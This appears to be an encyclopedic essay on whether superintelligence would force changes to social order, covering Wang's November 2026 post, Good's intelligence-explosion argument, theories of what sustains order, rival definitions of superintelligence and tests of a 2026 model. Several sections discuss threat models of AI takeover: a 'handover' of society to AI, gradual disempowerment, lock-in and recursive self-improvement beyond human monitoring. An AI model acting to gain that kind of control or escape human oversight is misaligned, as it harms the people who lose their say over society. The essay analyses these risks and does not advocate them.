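# Superintelligence and the Social Order

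## The claim, and what is meant by social order

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on whether the comparison is with one person, the best experts or large organisations. Social order is the durable pattern of rules that most people follow and expect others to follow. Some technology executives, researchers and politicians now think that superintelligence is close, and that society will have to change for social order to survive. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called for a new social contract. Critics reply that superintelligence is not coming, that it will take effect slowly, or that it will leave most people better off.

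### Wang's post of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced in a long post on X that "Superintelligence is arriving". Altman and Elon Musk had both said in July that the world was already in "the singularity" (Fortune, 2026), and Wang conceded the day after his post that the leaders of other laboratories had said much of this before him. But his post puts most of the argument in one place.

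Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes the post at length. In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 started to solve the hardest questions in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. Wang thinks those questions already took more raw intellect than most engineering or business work. Over the next two years developers supplied the context and know-how that the models lacked, and gains in coding and cybersecurity followed. By the time of the post, a model had helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Wang ranks that proof above any other human intellectual achievement. He reasoned that AI research is much easier, so models will be able to automate it and improve themselves. In his view, they need only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to reach superhuman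 performance in every field. Whole fields could then advance "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor", as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. In this debate, a handover means that people hand control of society to AI systems, either by choice or because every alternative looks worse. He also criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only open question.

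The proof behind the post has held up so far. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 21 November, two organisations that develop and use Lean certified both the statement and the proof, after members of their communities ran it through several independent checkers (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) was therefore already out of date when it reported on 23 November that the work had not been checked. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize, and the Oxford mathematician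 James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the argument (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

The certificate is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence for what Wang concluded from it. Lean can immediately check whether a model's step is valid, and very few fields have a comparable check. There is none for a pension reform or a drug trial. Alpöge also guided the project. By his own account, he pointed it towards a promising approach, and Claude then went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Finally, "experimentation", which Wang lists among the remaining gaps, may be a large one.

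Politicians who already wanted tighter control took the post as support. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said Congress should rein in the leading laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the incoming Democratic majority for the same pause and ban, plus a moratorium on data centres. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Roll Call covered in September in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, halt advanced AI work until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet department for AI. A narrower bill from one Democrat and one Republican, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the means to shut their systems down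 in an emergency.

The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of the post but noted that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down, or that government should make it. Wang partly addressed this in a follow-up on 23 November, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) prints in full. He cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model, and said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people rather than on self-improving AI, but he did not name any law that he would accept.

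### Good's argument

Wang's reasoning about self-improvement is about sixty years old, and people have developed a few terms for discussing it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI roughly as capable as a single human across most cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the transition from that level to superintelligence, which people call fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An intelligence explosion is the accelerating progress that this loop would cause.

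The last idea comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

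The argument establishes that a loop could start, but it gives little indication of how far or how quickly the loop would run. If each generation gained only half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first step, so there would be improvement but no explosion. Good's proviso about docility has held up better than his confidence about the rest, and it is roughly the worry Wang raised.

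### Four premises

Wang wrote about control more than about order. To get from superintelligence to the conclusion that society must change or break down, one needs four premises:

1. Superintelligence will arrive.
2. Its effects will come faster than institutions can adapt.
3. Those effects will weaken what sustains social order.
4. Only deliberate change will prevent a breakdown.

A person can accept any of these and reject the next, and for each there are people who do reject it.

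Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a theoretical cosmologist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote in response to the November alarm that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming." She sees the danger in the people who own the software. Even if she is right, much of the worry remains, because governments and companies can already use AI for mass surveillance and manipulation.

Those who regard AI as a normal technology dispute the speed of change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who gave this view its name, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use, takes time. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), even after a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories, companies would have to redesign how they work, governments would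 have to acquire expertise, and workers would have to decide when to trust the systems. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, quoted in the same article, fears that democracies, economies and legal systems were not built to absorb AI at the present rate. Superintelligence might also help institutions keep up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider this possibility and ask which problems can wait for such help and which arise too early.

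Wang's employer, Meta, denies that the effects will weaken society. In its August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that there is no single correct answer to what makes a good life, so it is best to give everyone a superintelligence to direct as they please. He thinks the danger lies in concentration, and he proposes wide distribution as the remedy. Wide distribution addresses that worry better than it addresses others, such as unemployment, because employers may need neither a person nor the superb assistant that person owns.

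The last premise, that deliberate change is necessary, has two sorts of opponent, and only the first strictly denies it. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek held that much of social order grows out of people adjusting to one another, with nobody designing the result. Someone who follows him can accept that superintelligence will strain society and still expect markets, courts and customs to adjust without a plan. The second sort includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, which expects an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, as *The Problem* (2024) sets out. Its researchers can grant that deliberate change is necessary, but they reject the hope that changing society around the machine would be enough, and want it not to be built. The blogger thezvi takes a similar position on the handover debate in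 *AI #197*. He argues that a promise not to hand over is not a plan, and that once superintelligence exists, all the known alternatives to a handover look even worse in one way or another.

The conclusion needs all four premises, so doubts about them compound. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41 per cent (0.8 to the fourth power). Breakdown is then less likely than not, but the risk is still far higher than most people would tolerate for the collapse of their society, so the case for preparing does not depend on being sure.

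### What holds a society together

The premise about weakening order is unclear until we know what order rests on. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are equal enough for even the weakest to kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies. He concluded that without a common power above them, nobody is safe, everybody has some reason to strike first, and nobody plants or builds, because they cannot count on keeping the result. For Hobbes, a sovereign strong enough to punish makes it safe to keep promises. But in *Behemoth*, his history of the English civil war, he added that the power of the mighty rests only on what the people believe.

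In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation" (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims the monopoly of *legitimate* physical force within a territory. Force is legitimate when people think the ruler is entitled to use it, whether because of tradition, the ruler's personal magnetism or a body of law. Legitimacy matters in practice because no police force can watch everyone, and a government that most people obey even when unwatched needs far fewer police.

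In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast explain why powerful groups with their own armed followers do not fight. In most societies through history, they argue, a coalition of elites divided up privileges such as land, trade monopolies and offices, and shut everyone else out. Fighting would have destroyed the income each member drew from these privileges, so each had a reason to keep the peace. In a minority of modern societies, anyone may form a company or a party, the government controls the army, and competition replaces privilege.

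Three supports of order come out of these accounts:

- Mutual dependence: people and groups keep to the rules because they need what others provide, and would lose it if cooperation stopped. The elite bargain in North and his colleagues' account is a case of this, and so is the ordinary exchange between employers and workers.
- Enforcement: someone can detect and punish those who break the rules, and is strong enough to deter private violence.
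- Shared beliefs: people think the rules broadly rightful, agree on enough facts to apply them, and expect others to comply.

The supports can partly replace one another. An occupying army can keep a city quiet with little legitimacy, though at great expense. The supports can also fail together, because expectations can be self-fulfilling. A sound bank can collapse because its depositors expect one another to withdraw their money, and a rule can fail similarly when people expect one another to stop following it.

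Until now each support of social order has worked through people, which gives ordinary people a kind of veto. Workers can strike, and officials can resign. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed in part because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI that could do the work of strikers and soldiers would weaken that veto. This, more than any single new weapon or product, is why superintelligence might affect social order itself. Superintelligence would also undermine Hobbes's starting assumption that those who have to live together are roughly equal.

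None of this makes order good in itself. Slave societies kept order for centuries.

### Disruption, transformation and breakdown

Warnings about superintelligence often run together three outcomes that differ a great deal.

In a disruption, many people lose their livelihoods or their standing while the basic rules hold. English textile workers broke machines between 1811 and 1816 as new methods undercut their trades. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital offence, and the government sent thousands of troops. The workers suffered badly, and some were hanged, but property law, Parliament and the courts remained intact.

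A peaceful transformation replaces the basic rules themselves, through steps that most people accept. Spain did this after Francisco Franco died in 1975. The dictatorship's own parliament voted in 1976 for the reform that ended it, elections followed in 1977, and voters approved a democratic constitution in 1978. There was political violence, and an attempted coup in 1981, but most Spaniards never stopped expecting one another to follow the law.

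Social order breaks down when people no longer hold this expectation. A national order can collapse while local ones survive. After rebels drove out President Siad Barre of Somalia in January 1991, no successor could enforce rules across the country, and armed factions fought over the capital. But in many places elders went on settling disputes by customary law, and the north-west built its own working administration.

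In these terms, people who say that society must change for order to survive are asking for a transformation in time to avert a breakdown. The handover that Wang warned of fits none of the three cases neatly. AI systems might run an economy and a state so well that people obeyed the rules more reliably than ever, even though they could no longer change them. Researchers call the slow version of this gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces their participation, and they use the term lock-in when later generations cannot undo the result. Such a society would be fully ordered, so a policy can maintain order and still fail to give people more say over their lives than they have now, which is what Wang asked for.

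## What superintelligence means

Wang announced that superintelligence was arriving, and Prescod-Weinstein replied that there was no risk of it coming. They disagree about the technology, but they may also mean different things by the word. Definitions differ on whom the AI must outperform, at which tasks, and by how much. These differences matter for social order because AI that outperforms the average clerk at clerical work threatens clerks' bargaining power, while AI that outperforms every company and government at nearly everything might leave nobody able to make it follow rules.

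### Bostrom's definition and three forms

In a late-1990s paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people in almost every field. He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he used the looser definition that became standard, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

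The looser definition no longer specifies which humans a superintelligence must outperform. They could be average people, the best specialist in each field, or all of humanity working together, and these are very different standards. An AI could beat every individual chemist at chemistry and still achieve less than the chemical industry does. Neither definition requires a computer, so a population of genetically enhanced people could qualify in principle, although hardly anyone now uses the word that way.

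Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind, which might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual environment. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thinking would take less than nine hours. But a week-long laboratory experiment would feel like about nineteen years, so this mind would be far better at mathematics than at anything that depends on experiments.

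A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. *Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's condition that the system's overall performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Adding members or organising them better can improve it. These improvements help most with work that can be divided into parts, such as checking a million contracts, and much less with work that has to be done by a single mind.

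A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*. It could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison is with other apes. A million chimpanzees, or one thinking a million times faster, would still not discover calculus.

These forms would strain different supports of social order. Many very fast copies of an ordinary office worker could replace office workers everywhere without having any new ideas, which would weaken mutual dependence. People could still read the copies' work and catch mistakes, at least in samples. They might be unable to judge the work of a quality superintelligence, which would make enforcement harder even if only one such system existed.

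### Google DeepMind's bar

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact answers so far to all three questions. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, including the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg. The paper, published in June and since revised, also describes four routes from AGI to ASI, but its definitions do not depend on which route developers take.

They define an AGI as an AI about as intelligent as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and an ASI as one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks and in all domains of human activity. This definition of ASI excludes systems with one superhuman skill, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An ASI must outperform the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could achieve,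 whether through its most brilliant member or through a team of the ideal size. Millions of copies of an AI working in parallel can count as a single ASI.

Comparing a superintelligence with people is difficult because people use tools, and the tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then having it do the task. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the date of the tools. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. That is roughly an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, and Genewein and colleagues judge that it would not be enough to build an ASI first. The ASI must also finish faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Against 30,000 experts,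 it would have to do better within a year than they could with 300,000 years of combined labour.

Nobody can run this contest, which would require putting 30,000 coordinated experts on one problem for a decade with the tools of 2010. The bar settles clear cases and leaves the rest to judgement, as its designers intended. They concede that a system that only matches experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, between their AGI and their ASI. Many of the executives who say that superintelligence is near could well mean something in that range.

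Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition based on "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent when it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. In chess, machines surpassed people before they stopped benefiting from human help. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for some years afterwards a good player working with a computer could still beat a computer on its own.

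They rejected this definition for two reasons. It sets a higher, perhaps much higher, bar, because people might keep using AI to amplify their abilities long after AI had overtaken them. It could also lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add no thinking to what a superintelligence does, somebody would still have to use it to make things that people find worthwhile.

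The rejected definition is arguably more useful for the question of social order, because it marks the point at which human work stops adding anything to the result. Until then, people and those who control AI depend on each other. After that, people would still decide what is worth making, but this role is a weak substitute for work. Workers can withdraw labour that an employer needs, whereas people who contribute only their wants have little to withdraw unless the law gives them money or a vote.

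The paper also lists limits that would bind any superintelligence:

- **Physics.** Information cannot travel faster than light, and erasing it costs a minimum amount of energy.
- **Real time.** Where a simulation is not precise enough, an experiment on an organism, an economy or a society takes as long as the thing itself takes.
- **Matter.** Building things uses time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible to reach with finite resources.
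- **Ignorance.** Measurements are imprecise and much of the world is out of sight, which limits both prediction and control.
- **Computation.** Some problems would take any computer far too long to solve exactly, though good approximate answers often exist.
- **Logic.** Some questions have no answer that a computer could ever reach, because of results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing.

These limits rule out omniscience and omnipotence. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, we cannot tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1750. Most of the limits are also so far above human abilities that they offer little reassurance, but those on real time and on knowledge already constrain governments. A superintelligence could draft a thousand pension systems in an afternoon, but observing how a generation of workers responds to one would take decades. It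 would have to rely on simulation, and the people affected would have to trust a simulation they could not check.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Behind the informal definitions in *From AGI to ASI* is a formal measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter, another of the paper's authors, proposed in 2007. It defines intelligence as average performance over every task that a computer could pose, with simpler tasks counting for more:

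Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action given everything the agent has seen so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess against a particular opponent, with one point for a win, is an environment.
- E is the set of all computable environments, with the total reward in each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
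- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Every extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If there were only two environments, with complexities of 5 and 8 bits, their weights would be 1/32 and 1/256. An agent with an expected reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.029. An agent with those rewards reversed would score about 0.007. Both have the same unweighted average, but by this formula the first is more than four times as intelligent. The weighting expresses a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simple explanations deserve more trust before the evidence comes in.

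Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in and initially gives simpler ones more probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores only when it expects what it learns to increase that reward. No agent can beat AIXI's average score across environments, though a specialist can beat it at a single task. Genewein and colleagues call this limit Universal AI and place it at the far end of a scale, beyond AGI and ASI.

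Nobody can compute the score of AIXI or anything else. The sum has infinitely many terms, so any finite set of tests covers only some of them. The weights are a deeper problem, because knowing K(μ) requires knowing that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some of the shorter programs never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will, so there is no general way to know that a program is the shortest. Researchers can write algorithms that approach AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need explosive increases in computing power for steady gains.

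The score also depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language shifts each world's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, but because complexity is in the exponent, a shift of 20 bits changes a world's weight by a factor of about a million. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an awkward choice of language can give almost any agent a very high or very low score, which in their view makes the score entirely subjective. It is also debatable whether average performance over all computable worlds matters much to people who live in one of them.

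The score therefore can't be used to test whether a particular system is superintelligent. It supports the more modest idea that intelligence comes in degrees and nothing special happens at the human level, so any line between AGI and ASI is a convention. Genewein and colleagues base their claim that AI is unlikely to stop near the human level on the practical advantages of digital systems instead. These systems can read, think and remember faster as hardware improves. They can also move to new machines, copy themselves with their memories intact, and share what each copy learns. People can do none of these things, and the gap widens as computers improve.

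### One quantity, and power

Some critics think the whole scale is a mistake. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Minds combine many abilities in different proportions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which almost no person could do, yet we don't consider squirrels more intelligent than people.

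The objection is sound when each side is better at some tasks, because the overall ranking then depends on how the tasks are weighted. But if one system is better at every task, it ranks higher under any weighting. A superintelligence in DeepMind's sense would be very close to that case. Kelly's point applies much better to the AI of 2026, which is superhuman at some things and clumsy at others. Researchers call such a profile jagged, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to have one. The exceptions allowed by "virtually all" also matter. An AI that is better at everything except winning people's trust would have a harder time changing a society than one whose only weakness is crossword puzzles.

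In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection, based on a distinction between intelligence and power, by which they mean the ability to change the environment. Human brains have changed little in ten thousand years, but human power has grown enormously because people developed technology and institutions. Intelligence doesn't guarantee power for individuals either, and few heads of government are the best minds in their countries. On this view, what matters about an AI system is which accounts, machines and decisions people let it control.

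That is true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. First, intelligence produced the technology, although over many generations, and a superintelligence might need fewer. Second, people tend to give power to whatever does the job well. A company that lets an AI system manage its purchasing because the system does it better than any manager has transferred power voluntarily. Wang's handover could consist of a great many such decisions, each reasonable. Still, the objection identifies something that institutions can govern. They cannot limit how intelligent an existing machine is, but they can decide what it may sign, spend or switch on, at least while people can enforce those decisions.

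### Weyl's older superintelligences

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences, because they can do things no person can do alone (*Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Harvard Gazette). He sees AI as one more way of mapping and extending human relationships.

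Weyl thinks that the usual picture, a machine that takes in information and acts by itself, leads engineers to build worse systems. AI that is cut off from people becomes dangerous because it lacks the feedback that would keep it stable, and less useful because it has no place in the way people produce things. His alternative is modeled on kaizen, the method of continuous improvement that Japanese manufacturers adopted after the Second World War. Factories gave line workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, and the workers then found improvements at their own stations. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about making a car, so they had to bet on what each most needed to know.

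Weyl also puts great weight on common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs in public. Common knowledge is close to shared beliefs, the third support of order. Weyl argues that divisive social media and, in China, government censorship damage it. As a remedy, he points to Polis, a tool the Taiwanese government has used to show people where opposing groups agree.

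Bostrom's definition offers an answer to Weyl, because a collective superintelligence must vastly outstrip every *current* cognitive system, including Microsoft and the Catholic Church. DeepMind's threshold is likewise above the largest organisations that people could form. There are real differences behind excluding organisations, so the argument doesn't rest on definition alone. A company cannot copy its best engineer ten thousand times overnight or work through a problem faster than its staff can talk. At some tasks, such as writing a novel, a group usually does worse than one gifted person.

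The most important difference for social order is that these older collectives consist of people, who keep their veto. A court can also imprison a company's directors, and its customers may go elsewhere. Societies spent centuries learning to use those facts to restrain companies and governments. Weyl is right that societies can draw on this experience, and keeping people inside AI systems, as he advises, would preserve the conditions it depends on. But he gives no reason to think that companies will follow his advice if leaving people out is cheaper.

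### The word in business and politics

Companies have adopted the word for their own purposes. Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone a superintelligence dates from a July 2025 letter, which called it "personal superintelligence" and contrasted it with plans to direct the technology centrally and automate all valuable work. The phrase describes who directs the AI, but not how capable it must be. A very good assistant could be called a personal superintelligence without outperforming the researchers in a field at anything.

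Microsoft's version goes further from the older sense. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very advanced AI that stays within limits, serves people and tends to concentrate on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. Under DeepMind's definition, a system that excels only at diagnosis is, like AlphaFold, too narrow to be superintelligent. Suleyman might answer that narrowness is an advantage because a specialized system is easier to control, but he would then be using the name "superintelligence" for an alternative to it.

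The word also attracts money. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 solely to build a superintelligence that is safe by design. Investors valued the company at $30 billion in February 2025, when it had no product.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump removed any standard for what counts as superintelligence. His executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The order applies to official letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes, and agencies need not rewrite old regulations or contracts.

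The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, defines Super Intelligence more broadly than its statement of purpose suggests. In that statement, Trump maintains that today's leading systems do much more than imitate human intelligence and increasingly represent a new era. The definition, however, covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, that law describes a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". This wording includes no comparison with people, so spam filters and software that recommends films also count as Super Intelligence under the order.

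Trump gave his reason for the new name at the United Nations on 22 September, complaining that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for Defense One, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. According to Hindustan Times, the aim was to improve the public's view of AI. A Quinnipiac University poll had found that 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. If that is the aim, the name is a risky choice, because many Americans know the word from people who want to ban superintelligence.

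For now, the order has little legal force. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that it changes no statute, imposes no duties on private parties and carries no penalties. Agencies have begun to comply, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops federal guidance on AI. Trump's statements go well beyond the order. On 8 October he posted that the White House regards anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY". On 28 November he posted that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new term mandatory. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes the post in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) but gives no rule or date. The SEC regulates what companies tell their investors, so if it did impose the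 term, a firm that sells an ordinary chatbot might have to tell shareholders that it sells super intelligence.

The order could have lasting effects through its request for a new definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language that reflects the capabilities described in the order, and to assess whether that language should replace the legal definition of artificial intelligence. The order does not require the proposal to be published, and no draft appears to be public yet. Only Congress could adopt the proposal. Arnold & Porter point out that if it did, laws that refer to artificial intelligence could cover more or fewer products than they do today.

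Using "superintelligence" for all AI in federal law would also complicate the debate about a ban. Sanders and Casar want to prohibit what Roll Call called one type of AI, but "ban superintelligence" would sound like a proposal to outlaw all AI, including spam filters. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, in which hundreds of public figures called for a prohibition, used the word for AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". That definition identifies what to ban, but an inspector could not enforce it, because a system would have to exist before anyone could confirm that it met the definition. The Sanders–Casar bill partly avoids this problem by naming precursors to superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement, a research practice that an inspector can look for without measuring a system's intelligence.

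James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the word "superintelligence" is mainly an instrument of power. In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, he argues that prophecies about superintelligence strengthen the companies that make them. If the most important event in history is coming and only a few laboratories understand it, it seems natural to let those laboratories set the terms. Political questions about who owns AI and who answers for it begin to look like engineering problems, and existing harms such as surveillance, badly paid data work and unfair automated decisions get less attention.

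The renaming of AI is good evidence for O'Sullivan's argument, even though it came after his essay. A government applied the grandest available word to every existing product, hours after the president had lunch with the industry's leaders. But his argument is about why people talk about superintelligence, and a claim that serves someone's interests can still be true. The motive also doesn't fit everyone who makes the claim. MIRI has no product to sell, and if it succeeded, the laboratories would lose the business they are raising money for. O'Sullivan's point is strongest as a warning about who gets to decide. If a society lets a company define superintelligence and declare whether it has arrived, it has already given the company part of the decision about what to do.

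### Testing the definitions on GPT-6 Astra

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to a real system. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of late 2026, on 3 September, and outside organisations have tested it.

GPT-6 Astra's best independent results are in mathematics. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of research-level questions. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. Because the problems come from many specialities, very few mathematicians could do well on all of them.

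GPT-6 Astra's weakest result is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September using its standard software for comparing models, and 99.9 per cent using software that relies on OpenAI's own memory-management features. Either number is defensible. The foundation prefers the lower one for comparing models, but a definition of superintelligence concerns whole systems, which can include memory software. Even a perfect score would show only that the system matches people at these games, and a superintelligence should far surpass them. The best score in March was about 0.5 per cent, so this weakness may not last.

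Benchmarks also leave out most of what experts do. The closest independent evidence on open-ended research comes from slightly older models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from unpublished papers to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they suggest that AI finds it harder to decide what counts as a convincing answer than to carry out the work. AI's social skills, which Bostrom's early definition included, may be more advanced than sceptics assume. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

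| Definition | The AI must outdo | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Nobody; it must match the median person at most cognitive tasks | Arguably yes |
| Speed superintelligence, Bostrom | A typical human mind, by being much faster | For much written work, but not for everything a mind can do |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom in the 1990s | The best human brains in practically every field | No, though it comes close in parts of mathematics |
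| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years, at virtually everything | No |
| "Human obsolescence" | The same system with human help | No |
| Legg–Hutter score | No threshold | Nobody can compute it |
| Trump's order | Nobody | Yes, as a spam filter does |

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the best evidence that a system has passed DeepMind's bar on a single problem. But the mathematicians who had tried before never worked as one coordinated team of tens of thousands, and because Alpöge steered the project, the proof is a joint success of a person and a machine. Even without those doubts, it would be only one task, and the definition requires passing the bar on virtually all tasks.

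In September 2026, a leading model met the weakest definitions of superintelligence and none of the demanding ones. Anyone who says it has arrived is either using a weak definition or predicting that the remaining gaps will close soon.

AI could change society before any system meets a demanding definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect today's AI abilities to become a cheap commodity even if the best systems stop improving, although they warn that more advanced work may need much more computing. Employers and governments could then run enormous numbers of AI systems and need far fewer people than they do now, even if each system were much less capable than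 an ASI.

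## How quickly AI could pass from human level to superintelligence

Takeoff, the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, lasts a few months in some forecasts and decades in others, and some researchers doubt that today's kind of AI will even reach human level. A parliament can watch the early effects and correct its mistakes if takeoff lasts twenty years, but may not have time to finish its hearings if it lasts one. Much of the disagreement about speed is over whether AI systems that do AI research themselves would get better at it faster than further improvements get harder to find.

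### Four routes from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes: scaling up, new paradigms, collectives of agents and recursive improvement. Developers can pursue all of them at once, and progress on one may help the others.

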